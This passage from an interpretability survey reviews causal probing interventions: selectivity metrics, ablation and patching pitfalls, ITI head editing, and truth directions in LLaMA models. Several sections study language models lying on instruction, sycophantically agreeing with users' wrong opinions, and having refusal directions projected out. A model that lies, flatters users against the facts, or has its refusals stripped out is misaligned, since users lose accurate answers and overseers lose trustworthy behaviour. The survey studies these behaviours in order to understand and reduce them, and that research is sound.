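An ideal intervention on truth would change all of the model's information about truth (completeness) and leave topic, grammar and everything else alone (selectivity). Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) use these terms in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* and measure both properties with validation probes, trained on separate data from the probes that guide the intervention.

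Suppose the intervention is meant to change a property to a new value. Let $\hat{P}$ be the validation probe's distribution over values afterwards and $P^*$ the distribution that puts all its probability on the new value. With $\delta$ as the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), completeness is

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

For a property $j$ that should stay the same, selectivity is

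$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_j^{\mathrm{after}}, P_j^{\mathrm{before}})}{m}$$

where $m$ is the largest shift possible from the starting distribution. Reliability is the harmonic mean, $2cs/(c+s)$.

For example, a researcher tries to change an activation from "true" to "false". The truth probe then gives "false" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. A topic probe gave geography 0.8 and history 0.2 before the intervention, but gives them 0.4 and 0.6 afterwards. The distance between the two topic distributions is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.5 and reliability is about 0.64. If the model's answer also changes, the change in topic might be the cause.

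Canby and colleagues tested several methods on BERT's final layer. The target was whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and the property to preserve was the number of another noun. These are the scores at each method's most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, switches the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
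| FGSM | Nonlinear, switches the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear, removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Each method has a strength setting, and turning it up far enough lowered selectivity. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this trade-off. A more powerful intervention can reach more of the ways a model encodes the property, but it is also likely to do more collateral damage. The ranking of methods is less settled. Canby and colleagues found linear methods more reliable in the last layers in the first version of their paper, but the version published in 2025 reports that nonlinear methods are almost always more reliable and that the trade-off remains. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

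INLP is the repeated projection that Elazar and colleagues used, and AlterRep uses the same classifiers to push an activation across the decision boundary. Part of the gap between the two methods may come from the measurement. INLP produces activations that mark the subject as neither singular nor plural. Every sentence's subject is one or the other, so the validation probes had no examples of such activations.

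Projecting out a single direction can leave the label entirely decodable. Jiang fitted a probe, projected out its direction and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 in one model and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. As with Tucker and colleagues' duplicated vector, other directions still encoded the label. On two tasks, removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions, which eliminated 78 to 98 per cent of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing as many random directions eliminated less than 4 per cent.

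A null result from a single projection isn't evidence that the model doesn't use the label. Jiang also argues that a large drop in performance doesn't show that the model needs the label, since the label is still available. That seems right, although a drop much larger than those in the random controls does show that the model depends on something along that direction. Jiang's experiments mostly used four-layer models of symbol sequences. In two pretrained models of 130 and 160 million parameters, removing 256 directions reduced performance on one task by 89 and 71 per cent, even though the label often remained partly decodable.

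### Self-repair, or a counterweight that was already there

After an ablation, other components can compensate for the lost one. This self-repair can hide much of the ablated component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the paper on the Hydra effect found that self-repair restored about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. Many researchers have described self-repair as backup, as if idle components become active when others fail.

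In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different explanation, which they tested on true/false verdicts. They used four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and pairs of factual statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the values of these core neurons with their values from the partner statement removed 53 to 57 per cent of the models' separation of true from false.

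Their argument depends on treating every ablation as a dose. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −3 on the true statement, far past the value for "false", and +3 on the false statement, which exaggerates the existing signal. Zero ablation would therefore push this neuron towards "false" in both cases, although the researcher meant to remove its signal. The same arithmetic applies to projection, which also sets a coordinate to zero.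 Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but pairs whose activations differ only slightly can receive large doses.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose and measured how much each later direction contributed to the verdict. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution was close to a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

with a slope reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 directions. In 52 of these the slope was negative. Such a direction, which they call a counterweight, works against the core neurons in the undamaged model, and its opposition weakens as their signal does. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91). A component that switched on only after enough damage would have produced a bend instead.

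Suppose a core neuron adds 5 to the verdict and a counterweight, which responds to that neuron, subtracts 2. Removing the neuron's signal removes both effects, so the verdict falls by 3 rather than 5. No other component has started working to make up the difference, but the smaller drop looks like repair. On this account, the ablation correctly measures the neuron's total effect and understates only its direct contribution.

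The evidence comes mainly from one task and one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues picked directions that promote or suppress words about truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. They also examined a circuit in GPT-2 Small where earlier researchers had reported backup heads. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, all as counterweights. Real redundancy remains possible, and a researcher who suspects it can ablate the likely substitutes together.

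### Patches that open an unused path

Patching can also find an effect where the model has no working mechanism. The problem arises when researchers patch along a single direction instead of copying a whole activation. To patch from input A into input B along $d$, they compute

$$h_B' = h_B + (d \cdot h_A - d \cdot h_B)\,d$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network of three hidden units. On input $x$ the units hold $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third passes $x$ to the output.

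Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit would have produced the same output, but here the third unit hasn't changed. The patch changes the second unit because the first unit differs between the two runs. Patching either of those units alone would not have changed the output.

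Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The right answer is "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer to transfer the order of the names from one sentence to another. Patching along it removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. When they dropped the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, patching along the rest removed only 13.5 per cent. In the same test, a direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, which fell from 140.7 per cent to 127.5 per cent (above 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average).

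Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the signal. After they remove the part that the output ignores, their patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly classify a direction that everyone accepts as illusory. But they left the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, it gives 5 again. With the same rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5. The test therefore doesn't distinguish between the two in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader complaint but not their calculation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network because it depends on the choice of axes.

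The second objection concerns GPT-2, where the patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without flipping many answers, since three effects as large as this patch's would together be enough to flip them. That is a fair defence of their measure, but the strongest evidence for the illusion is that patching the whole layer had no such effect.

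Tanyel and Ayvaz's analysis makes this comparison general. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $w$ the gradient of the output, which gives its sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, a patch along $d$ has the effect

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

while a patch of the whole activation has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$. Take $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$. The whole patch does nothing, because the output ignores the coordinate that changes. A patch along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of ½, and one along the perpendicular direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of −½. The two cancel in the whole activation, so the first looks important only because the researcher has left out the second.

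Any method that trains a direction to have a large effect tends to find directions like this. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction found by one common method produced three times the total effect at the last state before the output, where replacing the whole vector gives exactly the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the whole-activation patch at the same place and attributing any excess to the training objective. A difference of means has no such objective, and in this approximation it gives exactly the whole-activation effect if every pair differs in the same way.

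### Steering outside the normal range

Suppose activations have an average coordinate of 4 along some direction for true statements and 2 for false ones. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ raises a typical false statement's coordinate to that of a typical true one. With $\alpha = 20$ the coordinate becomes 22, which the model may never produce on any text. Later layers are nonlinear, so their response to a value like that may have little to do with how they work normally.

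Ahmad and colleagues' results give some idea of where this begins, since the straight-line law held until the core neurons had their partner's values, and the responses levelled off beyond that point. Tanyel and Ayvaz also cite a 2026 finding by Grant and colleagues that interventions can push a network's states outside their normal distribution and activate hidden pathways. A null result at an extreme strength is hard to interpret for the same reason. For instance, Jayabahu's failed attempt to make a deceptive model truthful used pushes longer than the typical residual stream vector.

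Expressing $\alpha$ as a multiple of the gap between the classes makes such excesses easy to notice. Ablation can have the same problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes them too far from those the model produces, so copying a value from another input is better. The component can produce the copied value, though it may not fit with the other activations in the run.

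### Directions that detect and steer but fail when removed

A small independent experiment from 2026 used the same directions to detect refusal and sycophancy, to steer them, and to "silence" them by projecting the directions out. For each behaviour, the author fitted a difference of means and a logistic regression.

According to the write-up, every direction could detect its behaviour on held-out data with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and every direction could steer it, with a larger effect at greater strengths. (The results themselves include one AUROC of 0.49, which the write-up doesn't reconcile with this.) Silencing was much less consistent:

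| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | reduced it | reduced it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | raised it by 3 points | reduced it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | reduced it | no effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | failed | failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The author's explanation is that a difference of means can be the sum of a causal part and a confound. If the prompts a model refuses are also more formal than the others, the difference between the means includes formality. A probe can use formality to detect refusals. Steering still works because adding the mixed direction also adds some of the causal part. But when the confound is the larger part, projecting out the mixed direction mostly removes the confound.

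Suppose the first coordinate is causal, the second is a confound, and the difference of means is (1, 3). A prompt with activation (1, 0) has the causal signal but not the confound. Projecting out the difference of means leaves (0.9, −0.3), which keeps nine tenths of the causal signal. On a prompt with activation (1, 3), the same projection removes everything. The explanation therefore works best for prompts where the confound and the behaviour don't occur together, and is weaker for prompts like those used to fit the direction.

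To test this, the author removed the direction of greatest variation within the classes, refitted the difference of means, and computed the cosine between the old and new directions. A cosine near 1 suggests little confounding of this kind. It was 0.12 for Mistral and 0.54 for Gemma, but at least 0.92 for both behaviours in Llama. In Gemma, projecting out the refitted direction lowered refusals by 17 points, whereas projecting out the original had raised them by 3. A cosine cut-off followed by a silencing test correctly sorted all 22 cases into 17 usable directions and 5 failures, but the author had chosen the cut-off of 0.80 using the same data.

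The write-up treats silencing as the only one of the three uses that proves a causal role, on the grounds that a model can't have been using a direction if removing it changes nothing. Jiang's results make that inference doubtful. For the failures in Mistral, refitting a probe after the projection would show whether the label was still decodable. If it was, the model might have relied on another copy of it.

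## Do attention heads chosen by probe accuracy make a model truthful?

Li and colleagues ranked LLaMA-7B's heads by probe accuracy to choose which ones to edit. They introduced this method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), in 2023, and its way of choosing heads is still in use. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025), for example, describes a method that trains one probe per head and edits the heads with the most accurate probes.

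### Shifting the most accurate heads

Starting from the probe ranking on TruthfulQA, ITI has three steps:

1. Keep the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes.
2. For each of these heads, compute the difference of means between true and false answers and scale it to a unit vector $\theta$. Measure the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's outputs along $\theta$.
3. While the model writes an answer, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the head's output at every new token.

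If $o_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $W_h$ the matrix that carries it into the residual stream, the stream after the attention heads of one layer becomes

$$x' = x + \sum_h W_h\,(o_h + \alpha\sigma_h\theta_h)$$

with $\theta_h = 0$ for every head outside the top $K$. The addition is the same for every input, so it amounts to one constant vector per layer.

Li and colleagues tried several settings on a tenth of the questions and chose $K = 48$ of the 1,024 heads and $\alpha = 15$. This value of $\alpha$ probably pushes a head's output well outside its normal range. If a head's outputs are normally distributed within each class and a probe on them is 83 per cent accurate, the averages for true and false answers are only about 1.4 standard deviations apart, and ITI moves the output roughly ten times that distance.

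The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models classified the answers. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, ITI raised the score from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent.

The gain on LLaMA-7B itself was smaller, from 30.5 to 43.5 per cent when Li and colleagues fitted the edit on 5 per cent of the questions. Using the same share of questions as worked examples in the prompt without the edit gave 49.5 per cent. ITI had little effect on LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy, which rose from 25.7 to 25.9 per cent. This measures how often the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones, so the edit changed what the model wrote far more than how it ranked given answers. With the same directions and settings,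 multiple-choice accuracy rose on three other sets of questions, from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU.

Li and colleagues also compared directions, this time fitting on half of the questions. A random direction scored 31.2 per cent at its best strength, barely above the unedited model's 30.5. The probe's own weight vector scored 34.8 and the difference of means 42.3. Editing every head along its difference of means scored only 35.4, which they took as a reason to edit few heads. These results show that the direction matters and that editing 48 heads works better than editing all of them. Because they did not test randomly chosen heads, the results do not show that choosing the 48 by probe accuracy helps.

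### Random heads and trained edits

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made the missing comparison between probe-selected and random heads on Alpaca, using 16 heads rather than 48. They drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed ITI's edit for each set, and tried a range of strengths. The probe-selected heads scored much higher ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

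This result supports the ranking less strongly than it seems to. Wang and Veitch point out that the ranking and the edit rely on the same statistics, which puts random heads at a disadvantage. Suppose a head outputs 128 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and a researcher has 1,000 true and 1,000 false examples. The difference between the class means would then have a length of about 0.5 from sampling error alone.

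If the real class averages are 2 standard deviations apart, a probe can reach 84 per cent accuracy, and the estimated direction will be about 14 degrees off. If they are 0.1 apart, a probe can reach 52 per cent, and the estimate will be about 79 degrees off. The edit at that head shifts activations in a nearly random direction, and random shifts had almost no effect in Li and colleagues' experiments. So a random head may fail under ITI because the edit is mostly noise, even if a better edit at the same head would work.

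Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at a given set of heads, which they found by training. Their data were 6,560 pairs of a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model's probability for an answer and $\pi_\phi$ the edited model's. Training uses an objective known as IPO, which minimises

$$\sum_i \left[\log\left(\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} \Big/ \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)}\right) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

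(The paper prints this as a maximisation, evidently by mistake.) The logarithm starts at zero and grows as the edit makes the true answer more likely relative to the false one. The loss is smallest when the logarithm equals $1/(2\tau)$, so increasing it further doesn't reduce the loss. With $\tau = 0.1$, the lowest value used in the paper, the target is 5, and reaching it means multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 148.

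The edit itself is a form of LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that adds the product of two small matrices to a large one. Let $o$ be the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, joined end to end. The edit adds

$$(a \cdot o)\sum_h W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream, where training chooses the vectors $a$ and $b_h$, and $b_h$ must be zero for every head outside the chosen set. Here $b_h$ does the job of $\theta_h$ in ITI. The difference is that the strength, $a \cdot o$, now varies with the input.

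The trained edit to all heads made Alpaca's answers almost entirely truthful and informative, a far better result than ITI's. Training an edit at only the 16 probe-selected heads worked about as well. In many cases, though, training an edit at the same random heads that did so badly under ITI also worked about as well. Wang and Veitch then picked 24 heads at random and trained a separate edit at each one. Five of these edits matched the edit to all heads, and none of those five heads had a high probe accuracy.

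A rate of 5 in 24 suggests that around 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would each be enough on its own, although with such a small sample anything from about 100 to 400 is plausible. This rate also largely explains the result for 16 heads, because the chance that 16 random heads include at least one such head is $1 - (19/24)^{16}$, or about 98 per cent.

### What the trained edits refute

This experiment tests localisation, the idea that truthfulness resides in particular heads. Wang and Veitch distinguish a very weak version, in which a behaviour is localised wherever an edit can change it, from a strong one, in which the location must be unique or at least necessary. The probe-selected heads satisfy the weak version, but so do random heads. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit alone is not evidence of localisation, and I see no good way to avoid that conclusion for ITI.

 

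The result is much weaker evidence about which heads the unedited model uses. An edit trained on thousands of pairs can create a new effect through any head that writes to the residual stream. Restricting $b_h$ also makes each single-head edit write through one head, but $a$ can still draw on all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a head with low probe accuracy could therefore get its information about truth from another head in the layer with high probe accuracy. Restricting $a$ to the same head, or using a constant strength, would rule this out. Location does make some difference, since edits at 19 of the 24 heads did not match the full edit. Wang and Veitch do not report how many of the best-ranked heads would succeed singly, so it is unclear whether probe accuracy predicts success at all.

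Probe selection still has two advantages over random selection. With ITI's simple edit, the selected heads work far better, which is a practical reason to use them, although steering probe-selected heads could lower accuracy in the experiments with COMPASS, a later selection method. With trained edits, the selected heads still scored slightly higher on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers than with what it writes, but they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence either.

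Even when interventions show which layers contribute to a behaviour, those layers may not be the best ones to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares how much each group of layers contributes to recalling a fact with how well editing that group changes the fact. The correlation between the two was 0.98 in the model LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

### Gains that follow the letter, and edits that do nothing

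A successful edit may also change something other than the intended property. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied an ITI-style edit to multiple-choice questions about social norms, where the options A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected". They chose heads by probe accuracy and shifted the heads' activations from one label towards another. In one of four models, the edit did not improve results on validation data. In the other three, they kept the edit fixed and reassigned the letters, so that "expected" might be option A instead of C. The edit then raised the score of the old letter more than the score of the intended meaning. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score compares whole answers rather than letters, so Li and colleagues' results don't have this problem.

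In other cases, neither trained nor untrained edits work reliably. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to combine six numbers into a target by arithmetic, writing out its search and backtracking from dead ends. By the end of the search, linear probes predicted the final answer's correctness with an AUROC of about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues took directions from probes and from differences of means, and also trained vectors directly to make a valid final answer more likely. None consistently improved the model's reasoning.

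### The heads that reverse instructed lying

Experiments on lying have found closer agreement between probes and interventions. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told Llama-2-70b-chat to lie about simple true/false statements. On scientific facts, the model was correct 96 per cent of the time when prompted to be honest and 4 per cent when prompted to lie, which is so far below chance that it must have used information about the right answers.

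Campbell and colleagues trained a truth probe on each head under one prompt and tested it under the other. In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred, with accuracy of up to 90 per cent. After about layer 23 of 80, many fell far below chance, some to 10 per cent, which means the truth direction had reversed between the prompts.

Patching pointed to the same part of the network. Copying the head outputs of layers 19 to 23 from the honest run into the lying run raised accuracy from 2 to 63 per cent. To narrow this down, Campbell and colleagues left each of the 320 heads in these layers out of the patch in turn, testing on 50 statements. Accuracy fell for only 46 of the heads. Patching just those 46 gave 83 per cent accuracy on the full set of scientific facts, better than patching all 320. The reverse patch, from the honest run's lying counterpart into the honest run, cut accuracy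 from 96 to 20 per cent.

Patching these heads also raised accuracy with other prompts and topics, though unevenly. With the original prompts, accuracy rose from 3 to 72 per cent for statements about companies, but only from 20 to 40 per cent for statements about inventions.

Campbell and colleagues chose the 46 heads by patching, which is causal selection, and used the probes only to compare layers. Their result therefore doesn't show that ranking heads by probe accuracy would have found the same heads. The study also lacks a comparison with 46 random heads from the same layers. The patch copies everything that differs between the two runs, including the effect of the instruction to lie. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal could reflect either truth or intent.

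### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, examined whether the heads that distinguish true from false statements also distinguish right from wrong opinions held by a user, as in "I believe the answer is X. Am I correct?" The study covers twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It ranks each head by how much its average contribution to the residual stream differs between the two classes:

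$$w_h = \lVert W_h(\bar{o}_h^+ - \bar{o}_h^-)\rVert$$

This selection is still correlational, but it accounts for the size of the difference. A head with a tiny but very consistent difference would rank high by probe accuracy and low by this method. Pandey compared this ranking with the effect of patching each head separately in three models of up to 8 billion parameters and found correlations between 0.41 and 0.61.

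In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks. Setting these 13 heads to zero raised the rate at which the model agreed with wrong opinions from 28 to 81 per cent. Zeroing random heads with matching output weights had less than a sixth of the effect on the logit difference. Mean ablation also had a significant effect, so the result doesn't depend on using zeros.

Accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly moved, from 69 to 70 per cent. The 13 heads had ranked near the top for that task as well, yet the model evidently didn't need them for it. It needed them to resist the user. (Pandey reports unchanged accuracy for Qwen3-8B too, but at 50 per cent, which would be chance for equal numbers of true and false statements.)

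At 70 billion parameters the evidence is mixed. Pandey compared a restoring patch, which tests sufficiency, with mean ablation, which tests necessity:

| Model | Restoring patch, shared heads | Restoring patch, random heads | Mean ablation, shared heads | Mean ablation, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +19.4% | +1.0% | +12.9% | +0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +13.1% | +0.7% | −5.2% | +0.1% |
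| Llama-3.3-70B | +13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

Pandey attributes the failure of mean ablation to redundancy. The shared heads are only about 1 per cent of all heads in these models, and others could compensate for them, as in the self-repair described earlier. But redundancy should produce effects near zero, and −20.1 per cent is a sizeable effect in the wrong direction. Projecting the sycophancy direction out of the residual stream did increase sycophancy in both models, by 10.5 and 27 percentage points. This supports a causal role for the direction, but it does not show that these particular heads are necessary.

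The effects also differ in sign between models. Zeroing the shared heads raised sycophancy by 53 points in Gemma-2-2B but lowered it by 61 in Qwen3-8B. One therefore can't tell from the ranking whether to suppress or strengthen these heads to make a model less sycophantic.

Choosing heads by patching avoids that uncertainty. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) studies models that abandon a correct answer after reading a persuasive appeal. Restoring a single head recovered between 35 and 73 per cent of the correct answer's lost probability, depending on the model.

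### Accurate probes in the wrong place

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, come closest to repeating ITI for sycophancy. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They measured the sycophancy rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect. They chose heads by probe accuracy and steered along the probes' weights, and did the same with MLP outputs and the residual stream.

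| Intervention | Sycophancy rate, Gemma-3 | Sycophancy rate, Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the attention heads reduced sycophancy in both models. In Gemma-3, steering the residual stream or the MLP outputs did not, although probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3 per cent on the MLP outputs. In Llama-3.2, steering either of these did no better than steering the heads in a random direction. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which kind of component to steer. It is unclear whether it was a good guide to which heads to steer, because Genadi and colleagues compared the probe directions with random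 directions but did not compare the chosen heads with random heads. The original ITI experiments also lacked that comparison.

They also steered Gemma-3 along ITI's truthful direction, which made both its first and second answers more accurate but left its sycophancy rate about the same. Only about a third of the 32 best heads for sycophancy were also among the 32 best for truthfulness.

### Why some interventions work and others fail

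One likely reason the results differ is the behaviour being changed. A model that lies on instruction or gives in to a user can often produce the right answer, and the prompt determines whether it does. Shifting the model's activations in the same direction on every question could plausibly change that. In Nwadike and colleagues' arithmetic game, each problem needs a different expression, which no constant vector can supply. TruthfulQA may fall between these cases, since avoiding misconceptions depends partly on caution and partly on knowing the answer. That would fit ITI's large effect on LLaMA-7B's written answers and its small effect on multiple choice. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

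The studies also differ in how rigorously they tested their heads. Nobody has trained edits at random heads for instructed lying or for Pandey's sycophancy task, and such edits might well succeed too. Their success would not contradict the ablation results in Gemma-2-2B, because ablation tests whether the unedited model needs the heads, not whether an edit at those heads can work.

The heads selected by ITI have not been removed to test whether the model's truthful answers depend on them. Li and colleagues instead shifted the heads' activations, and Wang and Veitch trained edits at those heads.

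## Do truth directions change what the model calls true?

Most of the experiments on attention heads judged an edit by the model's written answers, which can improve because the model becomes more cautious, not just more knowledgeable. A narrower test is to show the model a statement, ask whether it is true, and check whether moving the model's activations along a truth direction changes its answer. It usually does, but sometimes for reasons other than the direction representing truth.

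### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to find where LLaMA-2-13B might hold information about a statement's truth. Their prompt contained a true statement about Tokyo labelled TRUE, a false one about Hanoi labelled FALSE, and an unlabelled statement that Chicago is in Canada. A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, making the last statement true. They copied the residual stream from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's output shifted from FALSE towards TRUE.

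Three groups of activations affected the model's answer. One probably encoded the city, and another already encoded the answer. The third was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it, where the model has processed the whole statement but not yet the request for a verdict. Marks and Tegmark suggested that this third group encodes whether the statement is true, so they fitted and tested their directions there.

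They fitted directions to statements about cities or about which of two numbers is larger, then tested them on Spanish translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Changing the topic matters, because a direction that worked only through geography should fail on translations. For a probe with weights $w$, they chose the step $\theta$ along the probe's direction so that

$$w \cdot (\mu^- + \theta) = w \cdot \mu^+$$

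where $\mu^-$ and $\mu^+$ are the average activations on false and true statements. To the probe, the step turns the average false statement into the average true one. They added $\theta$ to the activations on false translations and subtracted it on true ones.

Their measure is the normalised indirect effect, computed here from the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) instead of from logits. A value of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Each cell below gives the effect of turning false into true, then of turning true into false:

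| Training text | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
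| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction trained on cities had several times the effect of the logistic regression direction. The two kinds of probe classified translations about equally well, so their accuracy would not have predicted this difference. Across the four training sets about truth, the difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons.

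But some of the gap comes from the length of the step. Solving the equation above shows that $\theta$ is the projection of $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ onto the probe's direction. If the angle between the two is $\varphi$, the step is $\cos\varphi$ times as long as the difference of means. At 80 degrees, which is plausible for a probe that relies on low-variance directions, logistic regression's step is about a sixth as long. A comparison at equal lengths would show how much of logistic regression's weaker effect is due to its direction. In the 70B model the two methods were much closer, and logistic regression reached 0.96 or more on every truth dataset for turning true into false.

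### A direction for likely text that works too

The last row of the table complicates the results because its training text made no factual claims. Each passage ended with either LLaMA-13B's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely, so the direction distinguishes expected endings from unexpected ones. In the 13B model, the difference of means for this text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the verdict. These effects are larger than those of any logistic regression direction trained on truth in that model, and larger than those of the difference of means computed from the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together.

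Marks and Tegmark point out that, among the translations, a statement's truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives it. A model could therefore judge these statements fairly well by whether the last word was expected, and making a false translation look expected could lead the model to call it TRUE. But the likelihood probes classified truth poorly, scoring below chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Marks and Tegmark leave open why such poor classifiers steer the model so well.

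Likelihood alone has an effect of 0.70, which considerably weakens the causal claim. Truth and probability correlate at 0.85 for city statements, so the difference-of-means direction for cities probably contains likelihood as well. Its effect of 0.77 on false translations could therefore come from truth, likelihood or both.

The row with negations is the best evidence that the directions capture something beyond likelihood. In negated city statements, the correlation between truth and likelihood reverses to −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives a high probability to "France", which makes the statement false. Averaging over both kinds of statement should cancel much of the likelihood signal, but the effects rose to 0.85 and 0.97. A more direct test would steer on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, but Marks and Tegmark steered only on affirmative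 ones.

A simpler explanation is that adding the step makes the model more inclined to answer TRUE regardless of the statement. This alone would push verdicts on false statements toward TRUE when the step is added and verdicts on true statements toward FALSE when it is subtracted, so the step would pass both parts of the test. However, Marks and Tegmark fitted the step on statements without a request for a verdict and applied it before the model was asked for one. This makes a direct link to the word "TRUE" less likely, but a general signal of approval would also pass the test.

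### Which features move the verdict, and which way

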